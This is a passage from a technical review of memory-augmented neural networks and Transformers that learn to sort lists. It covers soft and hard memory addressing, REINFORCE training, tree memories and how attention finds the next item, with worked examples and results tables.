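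On priority sort, the network with random addresses scored 67.8% on average over the test lengths. The baselines, which included the Neural Turing Machine and its successor, reached 60.6%, even when the best of them was chosen separately at each length. These figures appear to be shares of correct symbols rather than correct lists, because random guessing would score about 10% on this kind of task, the chance of guessing one of ten symbols. The random addresses helped, but the network still got about a third of the symbols wrong.

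### The Differentiable Neural Computer

DeepMind presented the Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine, in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). The controller still reads and writes by soft attention, but the memory also keeps two kinds of records. As Wayne and Graves (2016) explain in *Differentiable neural computers*, one tracks how heavily each slot is in use, and the other links each write to the next, so that a read head can follow the writes forward or backward. The controller can write to an unused slot, update one that it finds by content, or free slots that it no longer needs.

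The links form a table L, in which L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot i right after slot j. If a head has just read with the weighting w, multiplying L by w gives a weighting over the slots written next. This makes it easy to return a sequence in the order it arrived, even if its items are scattered across the memory. Sorting needs the keys in order of value, but if they arrive as 7, 2, 9, the links lead from 7 to 2 to 9.

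The new design also makes the earlier sorting method harder to use. A Neural Turing Machine can move a head by a chosen number of slots, so it can turn a priority into a location. A Differentiable Neural Computer chooses between free slots and content matches when it writes, and between content matches and links when it reads. It has no direct way to select a slot at a computed distance. The network can still sort, but the design favors storing items wherever there is room and finding the next one by content.

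Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) identified a weakness of content look-up in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*. The look-up compares the query with a slot's entire content, although only the part that identifies the item should count. For example, if each slot holds a priority followed by the bits of its vector, a head might search for high priorities with a query of 1 followed by zeros. An item with priority 0.5 and a single 1 among its bits would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with this query. An item with priority 0.9 and four 1s would score only 0.41 because the extra 1s increase the norm of the slot's content, so the head would favour the item with the lower priority.

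A controller doesn't have to store items in their original form, so it can learn an encoding that reduces this problem. Csordás and Schmidhuber instead let the network mask the irrelevant parts during look-up. They also found that freed slots kept old content that could be mistaken for current data, and that following several links in a row blurred the address.

### Reading and writing only a few slots

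Soft attention also takes a lot of computation and computer memory, because every step of training has to process every slot and keep a copy of the network's memory for calculating the gradients. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016), a Neural Turing Machine with 64,000 slots used 29 GiB of computer memory to train on a sequence of 100 steps.

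Their alternative, Sparse Access Memory, keeps only the few largest weights of each read, typically four or eight, and sets the rest to zero. It writes to the slots read at the previous step, to the slot that has been idle the longest, or to a mixture of these. The weights still vary smoothly among the chosen slots, so gradient descent works as before within that group, but the other slots receive no gradient. The same 100 steps used 7.8 MiB, about 3,700 times less. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds instead of 12 seconds.

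Despite the missing signals, Sparse Access Memory reached its final error on priority sort significantly faster than both the Neural Turing Machine and a dense version of the same design. Rae and colleagues used the original task, with 20 vectors in and 16 out, and trained with 30 random seeds. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the dense version, so better tuning does not explain the sparse network's lead. Like the Differentiable Neural Computer, the sparse network has no direct way to write to a location computed from a priority. Its success therefore suggests that the placement by priority seen in the Neural Turing Machine is one workable method among several, though the experiment does not establish which method the sparse network used.

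In another experiment, the researchers doubled the maximum difficulty, which set the length of the lists, whenever the average loss fell below a threshold. Sparse Access Memory reached greater difficulty than the dense networks on all three tasks, including priority sort. But the dense networks had 64 slots and the sparse ones two million, because the researchers gave each type about the same amount of physical memory. The result shows that sparse access makes a much larger memory practical, but it isn't evidence of a better sorting procedure, and it covers only list lengths used in training. Only the recall task included a test on much longer sequences, where networks trained on lengths of up to 10,000 still did much better than chance at 200,000.

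### The Continuous Memory Machine

Regan and colleagues tested priority sort again with a new architecture and more recent competitors. Their Continuous Memory Machine has two stores. The short-term memory is a sliding window of the network's activity over the last few steps. The long-term memory is a fixed number of vectors that the network carries along for the whole list. Each step proceeds as follows:

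1. A small network combines the new input with the current activity of the neurons, and adds the result to the short-term window. The oldest entry drops out.
2. A Transformer processes the vectors of both stores together. Every vector can attend to every other, and to an extra "sink" vector that contributes nothing, which allows the network to ignore both stores.
3. The updated long-term memory replaces the old one. The updated short-term memory serves only for the current step, and the original window moves on to the next.
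4. Each neuron has its own small network, which turns that neuron's recent history into its next activity.
5. The network computes its output from the way pairs of neurons have varied together over time, with a learned rate at which older activity loses influence.

The Continuous Memory Machine uses a Transformer to rewrite its entire long-term memory at every step. No head selects a slot, and there are no separate erase and add operations. Stored items can interact within the memory itself, whereas in a Neural Turing Machine they can affect each other only if the controller reads them and writes something back. That would make the memory a natural place for the network to compare priorities.

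For the main test, the networks received 20 items with 8-bit values and had to return the 16 with the lowest priorities in ascending order. Each network had about 500,000 weights. Regan and colleagues trained each one on 6.4 million lists with three seeds and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct bits a high probability. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 per bit. A wrong bit adds at least that much, so the loss also limits how many of the 128 output bits can be wrong on average.

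| Network | Test loss | Wrong bits per list, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Memory Machine | 0.0041 | 0.8 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 0.014 | 2.6 |
| Transformer | 0.027 | 5.0 |

The Transformer came last of these three even though it could attend to the whole list at every output. Evidently a network needs not only access to the items but also to learn to pick them out in order. The ranking may partly reflect the training settings, because the networks shared a learning rate and schedule.

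The Continuous Thought Machine, an earlier network with the short-term window but no long-term memory, had a loss about a hundred times higher than the new design. It still did not match the full design on sorting when it was given a longer window, a Transformer added to that window, or an LSTM in place of the neuron-level networks. When Regan and colleagues cut the short-term window to five steps, performance broadly improved as they increased the long-term memory from 2 to 128 vectors. In the main test, however, the window covered 20 steps, so it could still contain a trace of every item when the output began. That test therefore doesn't require the network to keep the whole list in long-term memory.

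Soft attention requires a lot of graphics memory. In a benchmark on copying, the Continuous Memory Machine needed about 22 GiB for one training pass, compared with 3 GiB for the Differentiable Neural Computer and a third of a GiB for an LSTM. But it was faster per step than the Differentiable Neural Computer.

### From 16 items to 50

For the length test, Regan and colleagues trained smaller networks, with about 60,000 weights, on lists of 4 to 16 items. Each item had a 4-bit value, and the networks had to return the values of the four items with the lowest priorities. The Continuous Memory Machine had 4 short-term and 22 long-term vectors, and the Differentiable Neural Computer had 26 slots. The Recurrent Memory Transformer read the list in segments of four steps and passed 22 memory vectors from one segment to the next. The researchers then tested all the networks on lists of up to 50 items.

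At 50 items, three times the training length, none of the three architectures could do the task reliably. The new one, the Continuous Memory Machine, got 72.1% of the bits right, compared with 68.2% for the Recurrent Memory Transformer, 55.8% for the Differentiable Neural Computer and 50% for guessing.

The memory's limit of 26 slots does not explain the failure. Although 50 items do not fit, the network only needs to keep the four lowest items seen so far.

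This procedure would require only a few more changes to the memory on a longer list. The item in position i is among the four lowest so far with probability 4/i, once i is at least 4. On average, a network would have to store about 9 items from a list of 16 and about 14 from a list of 50. The number it has to reject grows much faster, from about 7 to about 36. On the longer list, the network also has to compare priorities more finely, because the average distance between neighbouring priorities falls from 0.12 to 0.04, and it has to preserve any of the four lowest items that appear early for many more steps.

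The training lists were too short to require the networks to reject items. With at most 16 items and 26 slots, a Differentiable Neural Computer could store everything, search for the four lowest at the end, and never free a slot. This strategy would work on every training list but run out of room at the 27th item. Training on lists longer than the memory would rule it out, because the network would have to learn to discard items from the start of training.

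## Memory reached by hard choices: trees and pointers

Hard addressing picks one memory slot rather than blending several as soft attention does, so an item comes out exactly as it went in. However, gradient descent cannot train the choice of slot directly. Researchers have worked on this problem since 2015, and one of the best results for sorting came from arranging the memory as a tree.

### A tree over the list

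Andrychowicz and Kurach describe this design, Hierarchical Attentive Memory, in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*. The leaves, or bottom nodes, of a binary tree hold the list's items in order of arrival. Every node above them has two children and holds a summary of the nodes below it. The network uses these summaries to move from the root, or top node, down to a leaf. Each node holds a vector of 20 numbers. The controller is an LSTM with 20 memory cells, so it has little room to store a long list itself.

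Four small learned functions operate the memory:

- EMBED turns an input item into the vector for its leaf.
- JOIN computes a node's vector from the vectors of its two children.
- SEARCH takes a node's vector and the controller's state, and gives the probability of going right at that node.
- WRITE takes a leaf's vector and the controller's state, and computes a new vector for the leaf.

Before the first output, the network fills the leaves with EMBED, sets any spare leaves to zero and applies JOIN from the bottom up. A Neural Turing Machine has to choose a place for each item as it arrives, but here the places are fixed and all the sorting happens during reading. Each access then has four steps:

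1. Starting at the root, the network applies SEARCH at each node and goes left or right with the resulting probability, until it reaches a leaf.
2. The controller reads the leaf's vector, updates its state and produces an output item. In some versions it makes two accesses per output.
3. WRITE changes the vector of that leaf.
4. JOIN recomputes the nodes on the path back up to the root.

The same four functions serve every node, so the tree can grow without any new weights.

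### An example with eight items

Suppose the leaves hold the keys 7, 2, 4, 9, 8, 5, 1 and 6, and each inner node records the smallest unread key below it and which side that key is on.

| Node | At the start | After the first output | After the second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1, right | 2, left | 4, left |
| Left half (7, 2, 4, 9) | 2, left | 2, left | 4, right |
| Right half (8, 5, 1, 6) | 1, right | 5, left | 5, left |
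| Pair 7, 2 | 2, right | 2, right | 7, left |
| Pair 4, 9 | 4, left | 4, left | 4, left |
| Pair 8, 5 | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right |
| Pair 1, 6 | 1, left | 6, right | 6, right |

The first search goes right at the root, right again, and then left to the leaf with key 1. WRITE marks this leaf as read, and JOIN recomputes the three nodes above it. The smallest unread key is now 6 in the last pair and 5 in the right half. At the root, JOIN compares this 5 with the 2 from the left half, so the next search goes left, left again, and then right to key 2.

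This algorithm is selection sort with a faster way to find the smallest item. Andrychowicz and Kurach looked for this algorithm in a small trained network with eight leaves, 4-bit keys and six numbers per node. The network sorted perfectly and always visited the smallest unread leaf next. They found that one of the six numbers is above zero in an inner node when the smallest unread key lies to the right. They did not work out what the other five represent, but some must carry information about the key itself, because JOIN could not otherwise determine which child has the smaller key.

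The leaves are in order of arrival, so the sort is stable if JOIN selects the left child whenever both sides have the same key. The procedure also recovers from a search that reaches the wrong leaf. If a search reaches 2 before 1, the leaf with key 1 is still unread, so it comes out next and only those two items are out of place.

### Why sorting takes order n log n steps

A tree with n leaves has log₂ n levels of choices, so 8 leaves need three levels, 32 need five, and 128 need seven. Each access takes one SEARCH per level on the way down and one JOIN per level on the way back, so the number of steps per output grows in proportion to log n. Sorting n items therefore takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, as with the best conventional comparison sorts.

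Sorting 128 items with one access per output takes 896 SEARCH steps and 1,023 JOINs, including the 127 JOINs that build the tree. Soft attention would compute 128 weights for each of 128 outputs, or 16,384 in total. Plain selection sort would make 8,128 comparisons. When the list doubles, each access to the tree needs only one more level.

### Training choices that have no slope

During training, the network makes every turn at random. A small change to a weight might raise the probability of going right from 0.70 to 0.71, but this seldom changes the turn in any single run, so a single run provides no gradient for training SEARCH. Averaging over all possible turns would restore the gradient, but with 32 outputs and five turns each, there are about 10^48 possible sequences.

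Andrychowicz and Kurach use REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that estimates this average by sampling. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for what it does instead of from examples of the right action. Let x be the input, y the correct output and A the sequence of turns. The quantity to maximise is

F = Σ_A p(A | x) log p(y | A, x).

This is a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct output, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The gradient of p(A | x) equals p(A | x) times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of F is the average, over sampled sequences A, of

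∇ log p(y | A, x) + log p(y | A, x) · ∇ log p(A | x).

The first term trains the output in the usual way, treating the turns as given. The second term trains the turns. Its factor ∇ log p(A | x) is the direction that makes the sampled turns more likely, and log p(y | A, x) acts as the reward that determines how far to move in that direction. The program estimates the gradient from one sampled sequence of turns per list. This estimate is right on average but often very noisy.

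A single turn shows where the noise comes from. Suppose a logistic function converts a number x into a 0.5 probability of going right, and going right earns a reward of 1 while going left earns 0. The estimated slope with respect to x is 0.5 after a right turn and 0 after a left turn, which correctly averages 0.25. If nine other bits come out right either way, both rewards rise by 9 and the estimates become 5 and −4.5. They still average 0.25, but a left turn now causes a large training step in the wrong direction. Subtracting the average reward of 9.5 before estimating the slope makes both estimates 0.25, which removes the noise.

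The subtracted number is called a baseline. Andrychowicz and Kurach predict it from the controller's state with a linear function trained alongside the network. They also give less weight to rewards that arrive many steps after a turn, which slightly distorts the estimate but reduces its noise.

They got better results with a different reward, the number of output bits for which the network gives the correct value a probability above 50%. A single bit that the network gets wrong with high confidence can make the log-probability extremely negative, whereas each wrong bit lowers the count by only one.

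Another addition keeps the network exploring. If SEARCH gives one side nearly all the probability too early, the network rarely tries the other side and can't learn that it was better. The usual remedy subtracts α times the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is, from the loss. This changes the loss for a turn by at most 0.69α. Andrychowicz and Kurach instead add α divided by the entropy, which is 1.4α for an even choice, about 18α at 99% certainty, and grows without limit as certainty approaches 100%. They shrink α during training so that SEARCH can eventually make near-certain choices.

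Training also began with short lists and moved on to longer ones. In testing, the network always took the more probable side instead of sampling one as it had in training.

### Results on lists up to four times as long

The network trained on five million lists of up to 32 items. For comparison, Andrychowicz and Kurach trained an ordinary LSTM and an LSTM with soft attention over the input. Both had more weights than the largest network with a tree. The longer tests used 65 to 128 items and a tree with 128 leaves. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one wrong bit.

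| Task | Test inputs | LSTM | LSTM with attention | LSTM with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | training lengths | 99% | 25% | 0.04% |
| Sort | longer | 100% | 100% | 0.24% |
| Merge two sorted lists | training lengths | 88% | 16% | 0% |
| Merge two sorted lists | longer | 100% | 100% | 2.48% |
| Find a key in a sorted list | training lengths | 62% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Find a key in a sorted list | longer | 89% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
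| Add two binary numbers | training lengths | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Add two binary numbers | longer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A sorting error of 0.24% means six wrong lists out of 2,500. The longer lists averaged about 96 items, compared with 16 or 17 at the training lengths. If the risk of an error per item had stayed the same, the error would have risen from 0.04% to about 0.23%, very close to the measured 0.24%. The 0.04% figure comes from a single wrong list, so this agreement is partly luck, but nothing suggests that items became harder to place as lists grew. The LSTM with attention got all of the longer lists wrong, while the same calculation predicts errors on about 82% of them.

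The tree network made more errors than the LSTM with attention when finding a key, although it had only two memory accesses for this task, which required something like binary search. It also added numbers perfectly at the training lengths but got every longer sum wrong, so a tree does not guarantee that the learned procedure extends to longer inputs.

### What 5-bit keys leave untested

There are 32 possible keys, so JOIN might have to compare only 1,024 ordered pairs, and the five million training lists contain each pair many times. A list of 128 items requires two more levels of the tree, but every comparison it requires already appeared in training. The result is therefore strong evidence that the network can apply its functions in a larger tree, but little evidence about whether it can compare keys more finely.

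Merging allows a partial check because its keys were multiples of 1/300, so longer lists contain more keys that are close together. A list of 16 keys has on average 0.8 pairs of neighbours that differ by 1/300, while a list of 96 has about 30. Merging produced no errors in 2,500 tests at the training lengths, so the true error rate there is below about 0.12%, with 95% confidence. If the risk per item had stayed the same, the error rate on longer inputs should have been below about 0.7%, but it reached 2.48%. Closer keys are a likely reason, although the experiment did not separate their effect from that of length. A better test of the sorting network would keep lists at 32 items and use longer keys, including some that differ only in the last bit.

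### A priority queue, and a soft version of the tree

Andrychowicz and Kurach also tested the tree, without an LSTM, as a priority queue, a store that accepts items in any order and always returns the one with the highest priority. The memory started empty, and at each step the network received an instruction to insert an item or return one. This instruction replaced the controller's state as the input to SEARCH and WRITE. The network had to store each item before receiving any later instructions.

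The network was trained on sequences of 32 instructions. As a priority queue, it made at least one mistake in 0.08% of sequences of that length, and in 0.2% of sequences of 128 instructions with a memory four times as large. It made no mistakes at either length as a stack or as a first-in, first-out queue. The priorities were meant to be all different, but they had 5 bits, which allow only 32 values, and 128 instructions include about 64 insertions on average. The longer test must therefore have broken this rule in some way, for example by reusing a priority after its item had left the queue.

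A soft version of the tree computes the probability of reaching each leaf by multiplying the probabilities along the path, then reads the average of all leaves weighted by those probabilities, so it can be trained without REINFORCE. Every access involves the whole tree, so the computation per output grows in proportion to n instead of log n. This version was slightly easier to train but did not generalise as well to larger memories.

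The extra levels could explain this. If SEARCH gives the correct side a probability of 0.99 at every node, the soft version puts 95% of its weight on the right leaf in a 32-leaf tree and 93% in a 128-leaf tree, and the rest on other leaves. The hard version takes the more probable side at each node, so it reads only the right leaf in both trees. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) also uses hard attention to keep the weights from spreading out on larger inputs.

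### The claim to be first

Andrychowicz and Kurach state their claim to be first in two ways. The introduction limits it to networks that also generalise well to much longer lists, but a later passage omits this condition. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the Neural Turing Machine, which Graves and colleagues had already trained on priority sort from input-output examples. It holds only if "sorting algorithm" means a procedure that works on lists much longer than those used in training. The narrower claim stands because Graves and colleagues did not test sorting on longer lists.

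The algorithm came from the tree's built-in structure as well as from the examples. The tree combines items in pairs, keeps a summary of each group and updates only the summaries affected by a change. This is most of what a programmer would have to design to make selection sort fast. The network had to learn which information to keep in the summaries, how to compare keys, and how to mark an item as read. The researchers acknowledge a built-in bias towards working on intervals of memory, and credit it for the tree's advantage in tasks like sorting.

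### Pointers stored as probabilities

A pointer is a stored number that gives the address of a memory cell. A network can use it to go straight to any cell, but must learn to compute the address. In *Neural Random-Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) trained a network that works with pointers. At each step, its controller connects 14 ready-made operations, including reading and writing a cell, adding, testing whether one number is less than another, and taking the smaller of two numbers.

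Every number in the machine is a probability distribution over the integers from 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of memory cells. Pointers therefore use soft addressing during training, which let the researchers train the machine on input-output examples without REINFORCE. After training, they replaced each distribution with its most probable value, which made every memory access a hard choice of one cell.

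Sorting was not among the ten tasks, but several involved the order of items. The error here is the share of wrong memory cells.

| Task | Largest training input | Training error | Longer inputs | After the switch to hard choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse an array | 15 items | 0% | Perfect up to 50 | Same outputs |
| Rearrange an array into a given order | 6 items | 0% | Almost perfect | Same outputs |
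| Follow given turns through a search tree | 10 nodes | 0.3% | Low error at twice the size | At least 70% wrong |
| Merge two sorted arrays | 10 items in total | 1% | Weak | At least 70% wrong |

Sorting means working out the right order and moving the items into it. The network learned to move items into a given order, but it struggled most with merging, the only one of these tasks that requires comparing keys. Comparison cannot have been the main obstacle, since the network was given less-than and minimum as ready-made operations. To merge two arrays, it has to keep a pointer into each, write the smaller item, and advance only the pointer to that item. It must have relied on blends of cells to do this, because its results collapsed once each pointer had to select a single cell.

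Training was also unreliable. Kurach and colleagues found that even with the best settings, usually only about 11% of random seeds reached zero error, and only about 1% did so without random noise added to the gradients. At an 11% success rate, an experimenter would need 26 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Heads that move along a tape

In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) used hard choices from the start of training. Their network has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the input and memory heads can each move one cell left or right or stay, and the output head can advance or stay. REINFORCE trains these moves, and ordinary gradient descent trains what the network writes.

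The network learned to copy a sequence, remove repeated symbols, reverse a sequence, and repeat a sequence two or three times. It also learned to reverse a sequence when the input head could only move forward, which required the memory tape. With an LSTM controller, the network learned only to copy and to remove repeated symbols. The other tasks needed a modified controller with direct connections that carry a symbol from the input to the memory and the output.

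Zaremba and Sutskever include sorting among the tasks that were too difficult for their network. It performed reasonably well, but it used an ad hoc procedure that relied heavily on the controller's own state. The tape probably made a good procedure hard to discover. In a tree with 32 leaves, a random search has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the right leaf. On the tape, a head that chooses among three moves at random takes the direct route to a cell 16 steps away about once in 43 million attempts. Until the network reaches the right cell, the reward gives it little information about which moves were useful.

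The network either solved a task within 20,000 updates or never solved it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) describes the same pattern in later work on balanced brackets. Some failures occurred because Zaremba and Sutskever's early programs computed the gradient incorrectly. They found the mistakes by shrinking the task until they could run through every possible sequence of moves, weight each one by its probability, and compare the exact gradient with a numerical one.

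In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) trained similar tape controllers with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible move and picks the best. They did not attempt sorting, but their network learned to reverse sequences of 1,000 symbols. This worked only when the controller carried no state from one step to the next, and a controller with state failed in all ten runs.

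The cause was a shortcut based on length. To reverse a sequence, the head has to move right until it reaches an end marker and then turn back. After training on sequences of up to 10 symbols, larger controllers had learned to predict the turn after at most 10 steps, and their choice of moves became uncertain on longer inputs. The same problem appeared when Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct moves during training, so reinforcement learning did not cause it. With standard Q-learning, the success rate for copying fell from 90% with 200 controller units to 30% with 600. A sorting network could learn the same kind of shortcut by using the number of steps so far to choose where to read next.

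Better exploration helps with some of these problems. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, gave extra weight to sequences of actions that earned more reward than their probability under the current network would suggest. One task was to find a number in a sorted array, using a ready-made comparison and simple arithmetic on addresses. Their method succeeded in four of five runs, against one of five for REINFORCE with an entropy bonus. But none of the networks learned proper binary search. They began by halving the range and then checked the remaining cells one by one, so on longer arrays the number of steps grew almost in proportion to the length.

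### Sorting with pointers and a supplied comparator

In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) eventually got a network with pointers to sort lists of every length they tested, after restricting the information given to the controller. Their first network received the results of all pairwise comparisons and chose two items to swap. They trained it to imitate a simple sorting program on lists of 10 to 20 items. It sorted every test list of 10 or 20 items, but only 72% of lists of 5 and none of 40 or more.

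The second network had four pointers. Its only inputs were comparisons between the items at these pointers, between those items and their immediate neighbours, and between the pointers' positions. It could swap two neighbours, move a pointer by one cell or copy one pointer to another. The input was the same size for lists of any length, and the controller had no internal state for counting steps. This network made no errors on lists of up to 1,000 items. Because the comparator was supplied by hand, keys with similar values were no harder to sort than keys with very different values.

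Li and colleagues also trained this design by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it the steps of any algorithm. The network received a penalty for every step and a reward for every swap that improved the order. It again sorted all test lists, but it took about 749,000 steps for 1,000 items, almost as many as bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours. The available operations make a slow result unavoidable, because a random list of 1,000 items has about 250,000 pairs in the wrong order and swapping two neighbours corrects only one of them.

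The researchers then added function calls and swaps between any two pointers. These hard operations are enough to build quicksort, a much faster method that repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger items. With reinforcement learning alone, the network still took about 502,000 steps. It found a fast algorithm only when the training also rewarded agreement with quicksort. It then took about 25,600 steps, fewer than the 27,600 of quicksort itself.

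In 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a similar limit with insertion sort, which builds up a sorted list by moving each new item into place. They forced their network into one of a few discrete states after every step and trained it on the algorithm's intermediate steps. It still failed on lists of 16 items, the length used in training, until they added a training signal for the state of the algorithm's inner loop. It then sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items.

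## Memory that only grows: sorting with a Transformer's context

The model in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* marks an item as used by rewriting its leaf in the memory tree. A Transformer's memory is its context, the sequence of tokens it has read and written so far, and it can change this memory only by adding tokens. To sort, it has to find the next item to output at every step in a context that still contains all the used ones.

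### Why nothing in the context changes

Each attention layer gives every token an attention key, which is matched with queries, and an attention value, which is the content returned. In Transformers that write their output token by token, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore cannot change its key or value, so the network can compute both once and store them. This makes the context an append-only (or appendable) memory. With 16 numbers, a separator and three outputs, each layer stores 20 key-value pairs, and the next output adds another.

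Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* how this memory can still support an algorithm with many steps. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot repeat an operation as often as a long list requires. But the network runs again for every token it writes and can read everything it wrote before, so the context holds the state of a loop. When the numbers are distinct, the only state that sorting needs is the last number written, because every smaller number is already in the output.

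### One output step

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies small networks that sort this way, with a single attention layer and no feedforward layers. Two learned tables describe most of what such a layer does. One gives the attention score for each pair of current number and stored number, and in trained networks this score tends to be highest for the nearest larger number. The other gives the effect of attending to a number on the choice of output, which is mostly to copy that number.

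Suppose the input is 7, 2, 9, 4 and the network has already written 2 and 4, so the current token is 4. In an idealised version of the layer, each number larger than 4 loses one point of score for every unit it is above 4, and all other tokens score so low that they get almost no attention.

| Token in the context | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | 0.88 |
| 9 | −5 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 4 in the input | very low | 0 |
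| Separator | very low | 0 |
| 2 and 4 in the output | very low | 0 |

The layer copies both candidates in proportion to their weights, so 7 contributes more to its output than 9. The network writes 7, then searches for the smallest number above 7. The separator acts as a number below all others, so the first search returns the smallest item.

A soft read from a table of real numbers would have returned 7.24 here. The Transformer avoids this because each number is a separate symbol with its own output score, so when a read blends 7 and 9, the number with the larger share gets the higher score and becomes the output.

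The order of the votes tolerates more error when the candidates are further apart. With a slope of one point per unit, the scores for 7 and 9 differ by two points, so an error of one point in either score doesn't change their order. With 7 and 8, the same error can produce a tie. A steeper slope would tolerate larger errors, but the scores would have to cover a wider range. Ranking 256 numbers already takes a range of 255 points.

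### Two copies of the same number

This procedure always looks for a strictly larger number, so it skips repeats. A single attention layer without position information can't fix this by learning better scores, because its output depends only on the current token and how many times each token occurs in the context. Two situations can match on both and still require different outputs.

| Input | Output so far | Tokens in the context | Current token | Correct next item |
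|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2 | four 2s, one 5, one separator | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2 | four 2s, one 5, one separator | 2 | 5 |

The layer produces the same result in both rows, so the network must get one of them wrong, whatever its weights. This applies to any such network that has to sort lists of different lengths. A second attention layer can avoid the problem. Only tokens after the separator can attend to the separator, so the first layer can make the 2s in the output differ from the 2s in the input. The second layer can then compare the number of 2s in the output with the number in the input.

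Position information offers another. Qi and Zhong, in a project for a machine learning boot camp in January 2023, found a network that finds the item for each place directly, without using the item before it. If k items of the sorted list come earlier, the network gives each possible number x a score that behaves like

(k + ½)x − Σᵢ max(0, x − aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the items of the list. Raising x by one adds k + ½ and subtracts one for every item below x. The score therefore rises as long as at most k items lie below x, and it peaks exactly at the item in place k + 1. For the list 2, 2, 5 and the second place (k = 1), the number 2 scores 3 and the number 5 scores 1.5. For the third place, 2 scores 5 and 5 scores 6.5. Repeats cause no difficulty.

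The network computes the sum by attending almost equally to all items. It adds the first term by attending more to a start token as the position increases. It sorted lists of one to ten digits, including lists with repeats, and failed on only two of the million deliberately difficult lists that Qi and Zhong tested. This network produced all its outputs at once. A second network, which produced one number at a time, sorted only 98.6% of random lists correctly, even though it only had to sort lists of exactly ten digits.

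Qi and Zhong suspect that the second network got stuck between two procedures, searching for the next larger number and applying the direct formula. The search is easy to start learning but hard to get right when numbers repeat, and the network's scores showed a mixture of the two. When they hid the last written number from the query, accuracy on their tests rose to 100%. A third network, trained on ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14, learned the plain search and sorted all 3,003 possible sets. Its loss was highest on the set containing 0 and 6 to 14, one of only nine sets with a gap of six.

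### How training gaps shape the search

The earlier project *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* also found that networks search for larger numbers and favour the closest ones, most clearly in networks with one head. An attention head is one set of queries, attention keys and attention values, and a layer can have several heads working in parallel.

Urdshals and Urdshals gave their standard network two heads and trained it on lists of ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. Early in training, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they split the range into blocks, with one head handling each block. This lets the scores fall more steeply, because each head ranks fewer numbers within a block.

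The spacing of the training lists determined how far the division went. When Urdshals and Urdshals varied the mean gap by about a factor of ten, the networks learned slopes that kept slope times mean gap roughly constant. Each network learned to separate neighbours about as well as its training lists required, and there was then little pressure to improve further. Jumps between distant parts of the range were rare in training, and the network handled them badly. Three types of these jumps, each less than half a percent of the cases, had losses between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with about 0.03 for the common ones.

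A network trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7 developed a different arrangement. One head copied numbers over the whole range, and the other slightly suppressed the numbers it attended to. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss a little. On lists with ordinary spacing, this network had a considerably higher loss than the standard one.

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained networks on longer lists, but they did not study how a network performs on lists longer than those it was trained on. Their results suggest that it should do worse, because longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps, and a slope just steep enough for the training gaps may be too shallow for smaller ones.

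### The one-line program

Zhou and colleagues made a more optimistic prediction about sorting. They use a small programming language called RASP-L to describe what a Transformer can do easily. A RASP-L program has no loops or branches, and each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. The program can compare positions and step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on them because the result would depend on the input's length.

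They conjecture that a Transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a single Transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution. A one-line program can sort distinct numbers by repeatedly selecting the smallest token in the context that is greater than the current one. A short program can also copy a string of distinct symbols, but they know of none for a string made of only two symbols, because the network can no longer find its place by looking for the last symbol it wrote.

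The experiments agreed with the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with two layers and 16 heads per layer to sort lists of distinct numbers drawn from a set of 100. The training lists covered all lengths up to a maximum, and when that maximum was at least 35, the networks also had high whole-list accuracy on lists of 50. Networks trained to copy strings of distinct symbols also generalized to longer strings, but those trained to copy strings made from only two symbols did not.

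The sorting test was fairly mild because the networks had plenty of practice with close numbers. By the earlier gap arithmetic, 35% of gaps are 1 in a list of 35 numbers out of 100, compared with 50% in a list of 50. Zhou and colleagues also report the median of 20 seeds, which can stay high even if nine of them fail.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes that a task is easy to learn just because a short program solves it. It argues that a large Transformer with random initial weights will mix many computations together and need not find the short program. Later theory has replaced part of the conjecture with proofs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes two related languages, C-RASP and C*-RASP, whose programs come with a guarantee for longer inputs. The guarantee assumes idealised learning, in which Transformers trained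 on ever longer inputs converge to the same algorithm.

### Two solutions from the same recipe

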